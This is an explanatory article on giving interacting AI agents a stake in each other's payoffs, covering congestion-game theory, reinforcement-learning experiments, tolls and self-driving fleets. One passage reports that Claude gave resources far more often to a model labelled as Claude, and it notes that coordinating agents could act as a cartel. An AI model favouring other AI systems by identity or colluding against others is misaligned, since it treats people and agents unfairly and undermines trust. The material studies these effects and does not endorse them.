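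The levels depend on where training starts. Willis and colleagues also trained agents that had only ever played alone, rather than groups that had already learned to overharvest or neglect the river. These agents learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more than the estimated share, but they learned more slowly.

In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards slightly lowered the group's total. Five agents choose between mushrooms that reward only the eater, everyone equally, or everyone except the eater. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow. Selfish agents had already learned to eat the kind that rewards everyone, because they gained when others ate the new ones. Altruism had no conflict of interest to resolve, and the researchers think that sharing rewards made the best strategy harder to learn.

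*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) varies concern for others and concern for equality separately, mostly with two agents. The best agents in Cleanup put a weight of 0.3 on their own reward and 0.7 on the other's, and also preferred equal rewards. In a version where cleaning failed half the time, they earned 0.31 per time step, compared with 0.18 for agents that maximised the pair's total and 0.12 for selfish ones.

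The agents trained to maximise the total earned a lower total than those with the combined preferences. In all ten of their runs, one agent did nearly all the cleaning while the other picked apples, whereas both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs with the combined preferences. When Wei and colleagues lowered the weight on an agent's own reward from 0.9 to 0.1, the pair cleaned more, but at the lowest weights rewards became much less equal and one agent did most of the work.

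In Harvest, the combined preferences also beat maximising the total, by 0.72 to 0.58, but the researchers used only one random seed. They tested five agents only in Harvest, where they varied the concern for equality. This concern made little difference until it was extreme, and even then the agents overharvested somewhat.

### Language models in a crowded city

Language-model agents already have tendencies from training, so researchers can measure their concern for others without adding any. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) placed 225 copies of a model in a city of nine blocks, each with room for 50 residents. A resident's utility rises to 1 as the block fills to half its capacity, then falls to 0.5 as it becomes full. Everyone has the highest possible utility when each block has 25 residents. The researchers prompted the agents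 to consider both their own utility and the total, without saying how to weigh them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 always reached the optimum, while OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B did not. Li and colleagues call their measure the price of anarchy, but they divide the achieved welfare by the optimal welfare, so a lower score is worse. The two OpenAI models scored about 0.856, which is 1.17 as a conventional price of anarchy. A public message board raised o1-mini's score to 0.934 but left o3-mini's almost unchanged.

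The optimum is an equilibrium even for selfish residents, but the agents started from an uneven random arrangement. A resident of a block with 20 people has a utility of 0.80 and could get 0.88 by moving to a block with 30. The move would lower the other residents' utility by 1.36 in total, so an altruism level of 0.06 is enough to prevent it. When residents are selfish, moves like this empty the sparse blocks.

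If residents abandon two blocks and spread evenly over the other seven, the score is 0.857, nearly the same as for the two OpenAI models. The inequality index that Li and colleagues report is also close to this pattern's value. A little altruism at the start prevents this pattern. Once it has formed, even full altruists would stay, because a resident who moved alone to an empty block would lose 0.82, while the former neighbours would gain only about 0.62 in total.

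This experiment used only one environment and models from 2025 or earlier, so the split may not hold for other tasks or newer models.

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested more recent models in seven realistic settings, such as sharing a queue for computing time. They counted how often a model acted as if another model's welfare mattered, for example by comforting it or giving up resources. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 38% of the time on average, and the other four models 27% to 32%. These are rates of behaviour, so they can't be converted into an altruism level.

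A test in which Claude monitored conversations between agents comes closest to measuring the weight Claude puts on others' payoffs. If Claude intervened to stop one agent's hostility, other conversations went unreviewed. Where the number left unreviewed affected its decision, Claude always intervened when that number was below three, and did so less often as it rose to 200. Claude itself lost nothing by intervening, so even this test does not show how Claude trades its own payoff for another's.

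Claude's concern also depended on whom it thought it was helping. In a purchasing task, it gave resources 51% of the time to GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time to Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. If such preferences carry over to congestion games, Bilò's model of players who care about some people more than others is the relevant theory, and in it the price of anarchy can reach 17/3.

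### Altruistic cars that slowed the traffic

In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör, who each chose one of three routes every day. After 1,000 simulated days, learning agents replaced 377 of the drivers. The agents trained for 3,000 days while the human drivers kept their habits, then for another 2,000 while the humans adapted too. The researchers ran each version three times.

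| What the cars minimised | Change in cars' travel time | Change in humans' travel time | Change for all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own time | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Half their own time, half the average | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| The average time of all drivers | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Minus the humans' time (malicious) | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The altruistic cars were trained to reduce average travel time, but the selfish cars achieved a lower average. Akman and colleagues point to the difficulty of learning the altruistic objective. Taking a route that is a minute slower adds a minute to a car's own travel time but only 0.3 seconds to an average over 200 drivers. The choices of the other drivers, many of whom are also learning, can easily hide such a small change.

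The altruism level in the second row is tiny, even though half the weight is on a driver's own time and half is on the average. With n drivers in the average, these weights give α = 1/(n + 1), or about 0.005 for 200 drivers. This explains why these cars behaved almost exactly like selfish ones.

The theorems on mixed traffic neither predict this result nor rule it out. Brown showed that mixing altruists with selfish drivers can raise the total delay, but the bound on the harm assumes that everyone makes the same trip on a series-parallel network and that the traffic is at equilibrium. The drivers in Csömör had four combinations of origin and destination, and it isn't clear that the altruistic cars had reached an equilibrium.

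Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, obtained the opposite result with feedback on each car's own effect instead of an average. They re-ran each simulated day without a given car to measure how much it had delayed each of the others, then added these delays to what the car minimised.

They first used a network with two routes and 22 drivers, ten of whom were replaced by learning cars. Everyone taking the shorter route is both the optimum and the only equilibrium for selfish cars, yet selfish cars did not learn to do so. Concern for others didn't change the equilibrium, but it helped the cars reach it. Selfish cars' trips averaged 62 to 66 seconds, compared with 57 to 59 for cars that counted the harm they caused. The human drivers' trips fell from 64–70 seconds to about 51.

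On a larger network modelled on the town of Saint-Arnoult, with ten learning cars among 111 drivers, the gain almost vanished. Total travel time fell from 27,494 to 27,489 seconds, much less than the variation between runs. When the cars counted only the harm to other learning cars, the total was a second higher than with selfish cars. The method also needs a lot of computation, because it runs an extra simulation per car for every combination of routes that comes up in training.

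### Average outcomes and worst cases

| Experiment | Learning agents | Change in concern for others | Effect on the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Wei and colleagues | 2 | From none to equal weight | Total reward up 50% |
| Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues | 7 | α from 0.33 to 0.40 | Total reward up 83% |
| Clean Up, Willis and colleagues | 7 | α from 0.33 to 0.50 | Total reward up 27% |
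| Externality Mushrooms, Willis and colleagues | 5 | From none to equal weight | Total reward slightly lower |
| Saint-Arnoult, Psarou and colleagues | 10 of 111 | From none to counting harm to all drivers | Total travel time down 0.02% |
| Csömör, Akman and colleagues | 377 of 1,200 | From none to full altruism | Average travel time up 8% |

The gains in this table are compatible with the theorems in which altruism raises the price of anarchy. Those theorems are about the worst equilibrium of the worst game in a class, while an experiment measures the average outcome of a few training runs in one game. The losses don't confirm the theorems, since poor learning seems to explain them better than bad equilibria do.

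The choice of games also favours altruism, since none of the experiments described here uses a game that theorists built to show altruism doing harm. Willis and colleagues define a social dilemma as a game in which the total payoff is higher whenever one more agent cooperates, whatever the others do. A full altruist who chooses between cooperating and defecting in such a game should always cooperate, so altruism cannot create a bad equilibrium. The three-player routing game from earlier does not meet this definition, because the first player to leave the long routes raises the total delay.

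Willis and colleagues begin with selfish agents and lower their self-interest step by step. This resembles the gradual change Milchtaich studied, in which a stable outcome of a symmetric game stays as good or improves. The method tests whether altruism frees a group from a bad selfish outcome, but it would rarely find an outcome that only altruists get stuck in, because the agents would have to start in it.

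Learning agents may also leave the worst equilibria because they experiment. As noted earlier, players in the worst cases are often indifferent between their bad choice and their optimal one, so a few random deviations could dislodge them. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) cites a related result that, in games where players choose resources to earn payoffs, the guarantee improves the more players prefer their equilibrium choices to their part of the optimum. Experimenting may help altruists less, since they can strictly prefer the bad route in the three-player game.

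The smoothness bounds are informative about learners only if the learners have low regret, and none of these experiments reports regret. The altruistic cars in Csömör probably had high regret, because many of them took slow routes that did little to help anyone else. For agents like these, the regret term could be larger than the rest of the bound.

Researchers usually can't calculate the price of anarchy of a trained group because they don't know the optimum. In Commons Harvest, seven agents that shared all their rewards equally earned less in total than one agent playing alone, so they would have done better if six of them had stayed idle. Willis and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating, and they compare each group with the best trained group instead of the true optimum.

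In *D3C*, Gemp, Duéñez-Guzmán and McKee (2020) derived an upper bound on the price of anarchy that agents can estimate with little computation while they learn. To lower this bound, the agents adjusted how much weight they gave to each other's rewards. This improved the results for each agent and for the group in several social dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma and a traffic network with Braess's paradox. The agents learned the weights in each game, so they did not need a level of altruism fixed in advance.

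## Should designers give interacting AI agents a stake in each other's payoffs?

Giving agents a stake in each other's payoffs works well when every agent has one and no single agent has much effect on the others. It is less reliable when only some agents have one, or when a few large agents choose one at a time. In those cases designers can often get a better guarantee by using a different cost function, charging tolls, or letting agents choose in groups.

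### The arguments on each side

Agents who all want the lowest total cost have no conflict of interest. In nonatomic traffic, they reach the optimum on every network, so Brown considers altruism the natural choice for a planner who could program every driver. In games with fewer and larger players, full altruism makes every optimum an equilibrium, and partial altruism is often enough to sustain cooperation in a social dilemma. Experiments with learning agents mostly support these results.

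The main argument against giving agents a stake in each other's payoffs is that agents with a common goal can still settle on a poor outcome. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where two drivers can have a total delay of 6 when 2 is possible. One network with these totals gives each driver a direct road, or a detour over two private roads and the other driver's direct road. Every road takes one hour per user. If both drivers take their detours, each travels for 3 hours. A selfish driver would switch to the direct road and travel for 2 hours, but this would delay the other driver by an hour. The total would stay at 6, so a full altruist has no reason to switch.

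In atomic congestion games with linear delays, the price of anarchy can reach 3 when all players are fully altruistic, compared with 2.5 when they are selfish. Partial adoption is a separate problem, because a mix of altruistic and selfish traffic can be slower than entirely selfish traffic.

### How likely the bad cases are

In the two-driver network, a second car doubles a road's delay, but on most real roads one more car makes almost no difference. For delays of the form ax + b, Paccagnan and Gairing (2021, *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*) measure this effect by q, the largest value on any road of a/(a + b), which is the share of a lone driver's delay that comes from the driver's own presence. They note that this share is small in the road networks that transport researchers use as test cases, such as one of Sioux Falls.

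A small q also limits the harm that altruists can do. A full altruist who leaves a road with x users saves the group a(2x − 1) + b, and one who joins it costs the group a(2x + 1) + b. Let y be the number of users in the optimum. At an equilibrium the savings from switching do not exceed the costs, and rearranging this gives

C(s) ≤ C(s\*) + Σ [2ay − a(x − y)(x − y − 1)], summed over the roads.

The last product is never negative for whole numbers, and ay is at most q times the road's total delay in the optimum. The social cost is therefore at most 1 + 2q times the lowest possible. If q is 1%, every equilibrium of full altruists is within 2% of the optimum. With selfish drivers, the social cost can still be up to a third above the optimum, because many small cars can recreate Pigou's two roads. The altruists' guarantee is better whenever q is below 1/6.

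So a designer of ten warehouse robots should worry more about the comparison of 3 with 2.5 than a designer of ten thousand cars should. The argument covers only congestion with linear delays and assumes that everyone is fully altruistic. It doesn't apply to cost sharing, where the first player to open a facility pays for all of it.

Defenders of altruism can also reply that a designer may choose where the agents start. The best equilibrium of full altruists is optimal, while the best equilibrium of selfish players can have 1.58 times the minimum total delay. But the designer would have to find the optimum first, which can be very hard. Paccagnan and Gairing prove that for linear delays, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a total delay below twice the minimum, even if it controls every agent (assuming, as most computer scientists believe, that P ≠ NP). They also show that efficient algorithms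 can get arbitrarily close to that factor.

Altruism is useful here because it keeps agents from ending up worse than they started. If the designer computes an outcome with a total of about twice the minimum, assigns it to full altruists and lets them move one at a time, every move lowers the total, so they finish at about twice the minimum or better. Selfish agents with the same start may move to a worse outcome. The designer must prevent simultaneous moves, since two altruists who each leave a crowded road for the same empty one can raise the total.

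### Designing a cost function for the worst case

A designer who writes the agents' objectives can choose ones that are neither selfish nor altruistic. Chandan and colleagues treat choosing an objective for artificial agents and choosing tolls for people as the same mathematical problem. In both, the designer sets the cost that each road user perceives, while the social cost remains the true total.

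Paccagnan and colleagues find the best such cost that depends only on the road's own delay function and its number of users. These local costs don't require anyone to know the network or where the others are going. For linear delays, they lower the price of anarchy to about 2.012, a bound that also holds for coarse correlated equilibria.

The proof is short once the right costs are known. Suppose that a road's true delay equals its number of users, and let f(x) be the delay that each of x users perceives. The designer wants a number ρ, as large as possible, such that for all whole numbers x and y

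y·f(x + 1) − x·f(x) ≤ y² − ρx².

At an equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so the left side, summed over the roads, is at least zero. The right side is then also at least zero, so C(s) is at most C(s\*)/ρ. The best possible ρ is about 0.497, which gives the bound of 2.012.

Paccagnan and colleagues set f(1) = 1 and make each later value as large as the inequality allows. With x = y = 1, for instance, f(2) can be at most 1 + 1 − 0.497 = 1.503. The table gives the first few values.

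| Users on the road | Selfish | Fully altruistic | Designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 2.02 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 2.58 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 3.19 |

The designed cost rises more slowly than the true delay, while the altruistic cost rises faster. The designed cost corresponds to an altruism level α of about −0.5 with two users and −0.45 with five or six. An agent that minimises it therefore resembles a spiteful player, although the designer wants to reduce everyone's delay.

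Like mild spite, the designed cost leads players to leave the long routes in the three-player game when every road's delay equals its number of users. A player on a long route perceives a delay of 4.01, which would fall to 3.52 if that player alone switched to the short route. The player therefore switches, and the others follow.

Agents with the designed cost do worse in some games that other agents handle well. Suppose that one driver must use a road whose delay in hours equals its number of users, and a second can join it or take a private road of 1.8 hours. A selfish or altruistic second driver takes the private road, for a total of 2.8 hours. A second driver with the designed cost perceives sharing as taking 1.5 hours and joins, so the total in the only equilibrium is 4 hours. Paccagnan and colleagues leave open how much performance a design for the worst case loses by more optimistic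 measures.

The gap between the price of anarchy under altruism and under the designed cost widens as delays get steeper. The table gives the price of anarchy by the degree of the delay functions.

| Degree | Selfish | Fully altruistic | Designed local cost | Best fixed toll on each road | Tolls based on the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.01 | 2.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.10 | 5.33 | 5 |
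| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 15.55 | 18.36 | 15 |
| 4 | 267.64 | 391.00 | 55.45 | 89.41 | 52 |

### Letting agents choose together

Full altruists do better if they can move in groups. Ferguson and colleagues ask how large the groups must be before altruists outperform selfish agents who act alone. They average over all groups of a given size, which gives a simple formula when delays are linear.

Let n be the number of players, and suppose that any group of up to k can switch together. If a random group of k players includes you, the chance that it also includes some particular other player is r = (k − 1)/(n − 1). Suppose that such a group switches to its part of the optimum. On a road whose delay equals its number of users, with x users at the equilibrium and y in the optimum, the average change in total delay is proportional to at most

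2x(y − x) + r(y − x)² + (1 − r)(x + y).

Since no group can lower the total, these terms add up to at least zero. Subtracting this expression from (3 − 2r)y² − x² leaves

(1 − r)·[(x − y)(x − y − 1) + 2y(y − 1)],

which is never negative for whole numbers. The ratio is therefore at most 3 − 2r, or

3 − 2(k − 1)/(n − 1).

The games that Ferguson and colleagues construct reach this bound exactly if there are at least three players.

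Altruistic agents have a better guarantee than selfish agents once a player can coordinate with more than a quarter of the others. That share must be about half for altruism to give a better guarantee than the designed local cost.

| Number of agents | Group size needed to beat selfish agents (2.5) | Group size needed to beat the designed cost (2.012) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 100 | 26 | 50 |
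| 1,000 | 251 | 495 |

Coordination in pairs hardly changes the worst case for a large population, lowering the ratio from 3 to 2.998 for a thousand agents. Large groups are harder to organise, since a hundred agents can form about 7 × 10²³ groups of 26, and each group has to find its best joint move. But these are worst cases over all games. In a particular game a few well-chosen pairs may be enough, and in the two-driver network it is enough for the two drivers to talk once.

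### Tolls and forecasts

Tolls can influence agents that the designer did not build, because a road authority can charge every car, while a company can set the rewards of only its own. If all drivers trade money for time at the same known rate, a toll can reproduce any of the local costs in the table, including the altruistic one.

Tolls that use information about the whole network do slightly better than local costs. Paccagnan and Gairing first solve an easier problem, in which agents can split themselves between roads and the number of users on each road varies at random around its planned average, and then set the tolls from the solution. For linear delays, the resulting price of anarchy is arbitrarily close to 2 in general, and to 1 + q if q limits how much one user matters. No efficient method can guarantee a lower price of anarchy, so the local design is within 1% of the best guarantee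 for the class. The corresponding limit for full altruists was 1 + 2q.

*Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2026) studies designers who can only make resources slower, for instance by holding back traffic. Any delay they add counts towards the social cost, so it helps to know in advance how many users will come. The paper's mechanism uses a forecast of demand and a number β that expresses confidence in it. For atomic games with linear delays, β lies between 1 and 2, and some equilibrium has a social cost of at most 2/β times the optimum if the forecast is right and at most 2β times the optimum if it is wrong. With full confidence (β = 2), some equilibrium is therefore optimal when the forecast is right, but the guarantee weakens to 4 times the optimum when it is wrong.

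These guarantees concern the best equilibrium, so someone still has to steer the agents to it. A mechanism could avoid this by making every equilibrium optimal when the forecast is right, but Christodoulou and colleagues prove that its loss would then be unbounded when the forecast is wrong. In nonatomic games, if a mechanism is optimal for a perfect forecast, even a tiny forecasting error can bring back the original price of anarchy, except in networks with a single origin and destination. Altruism and marginal-cost tolls don't need a forecast in nonatomic traffic, because they respond to the actual traffic.

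### What a designer would check

Whether to give agents a stake in each other's payoffs depends mostly on the class of game. For Vetta's investment games, Chen and colleagues show that the price-of-anarchy guarantee is the same at every level of altruism, so a designer can decide on other grounds. In other games, the designer can list the arrangements the agents might get stuck in and check who bears the cost when the first agent leaves. If that first move hurts the others, the designer needs to let agents move together or change the cost function.

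The designer also needs to know what share of agents will have the altruistic term and whether they face the same options as the rest. That share may fall, because owners have a reason to remove the term if their altruistic agents do worse than selfish ones in the same system.

To coordinate, agents must be able to commit to moving at the same time, not just exchange messages. Coordination improves the worst case only if the groups are large enough. If agents count only their group's payoffs, they may act as a cartel against everyone else.

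Finally, adding players' payoffs together makes sense only if they share a scale. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) gives a two-player example in which multiplying one player's payoffs by 3 raises the price of anarchy from 3/2 to 13/8 without changing the equilibrium. A Prisoner's Dilemma produces the same two values if two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and a lone defector earns 4 while the cooperator earns 1.

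The rescaling changes only the measure of welfare when players are selfish, but it also changes how altruists behave. Suppose each player maximises their own payoff plus the total payoff, which corresponds to α = ½. With the original payoffs, mutual cooperation is stable, because a defector's gain of 1 is offset by a fall of 1 in the total. After the rescaling, the first player defects, because doing so gains them 3 and raises the total from 12 to 13. The second player keeps cooperating, because defecting would gain them 1 but lower the total by 5. In the original units, the first player now gets 4 and the second gets 1.

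Learning agents' rewards have arbitrary units, so this can happen by accident when two developers train their agents separately. It also gives developers a reason to inflate their agents' rewards.

Shilov and colleagues propose measuring welfare by the product of payoffs instead of the sum, where each payoff is positive and measured from a fixed baseline. Multiplying one player's payoffs by 3 then multiplies the welfare of every outcome by 3, so the factor cancels from the ratio, which stays at 9/4 in their example. They caution that how well such a ratio measures the true loss from decentralisation still depends on whether the players' payoffs are comparable. This measure may be unnecessary when all agents report payoffs in the same unit, such as minutes or dollars.

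### A fleet of self-driving cars among human drivers

Suppose a company's cars make up 30% of the traffic on Pigou's two roads, and the other 70% are human drivers who always take the faster road. The highway takes an hour, and the shortcut takes x hours when a share x of the traffic uses it. The company can program its cars in several ways.

| What the cars minimise | Share of all traffic on the shortcut | Average trip, company's cars | Average trip, humans | Average trip, everyone |
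|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own time | 100% | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| The fleet's total time | 85% | 55.5 min | 51 min | 52.4 min |
| Own time, with α = 0.29 | 78% | 56.6 min | 46.5 min | 49.5 min |
| Everyone's total time | 70% | 60 min | 42 min | 47.4 min |

The lowest possible average is 45 minutes, so a fully altruistic fleet achieves 84% of the possible gain with 30% of the traffic. Its passengers gain nothing, because they still spend an hour on the highway while the humans get through in 42 minutes. A passenger could save 18 minutes by switching to a selfish car, so the company would probably lose customers unless the city paid it or charged the other drivers. Hill and Brown recommend a weight of 0.29 when the designer does not know how many cars will join. This weight makes the average only about 2 minutes longer than full altruism does, and it leaves the fleet's passengers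 better off than before.

The two roads meet most of the designer's conditions, because everyone may use either road, delays are in minutes, and one car has almost no effect. Other parts of a city may not meet them. Paccagnan and Gairing point out that a few vehicles can noticeably change the congestion in a city centre with narrow streets, so the results for atomic games become relevant there. Passengers may also value their time very differently, and then total time is a poor measure of what they lose.

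Restricted access is the greater danger. In Brown's three-road network, where the altruistic half of the traffic cannot use road C, those cars move from road B to the slow road A and total delay rises by 50%. The same conditions can arise when a city bars self-driving cars from a road or a company's maps leave one out. A partial weight of α = 0.29 avoids the harm in this network because the altruistic cars treat road B as taking 1.29 hours, less than the 2 hours on road A, and so stay on B.

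Coordination within the fleet does not solve this problem if the fleet takes the human drivers' routes as given. Suppose road A takes 1.9 hours, so that the altruistic cars strictly prefer it. Once they are on A and human drivers have filled B, each car that returned to B would add 2 hours to the total and save only 1.9. The fleet therefore stays on A whether its cars decide one at a time or together, and the total stays at 1.45 hours instead of 1.

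A company that routes its whole fleet centrally can instead predict how the humans will respond. Brown notes that this approach, called Stackelberg routing, has good guarantees on simple networks and negative results on complex ones. In the three-road network, every car the company moves from B to A lets a human driver move from C to B, where the trip takes just as long. Moving a share y of the traffic to A therefore adds 0.9y hours to the total and saves nothing, so the company would keep all its cars on B. It would have the same objective as the altruistic cars but would count the traffic that its own decision attracts.
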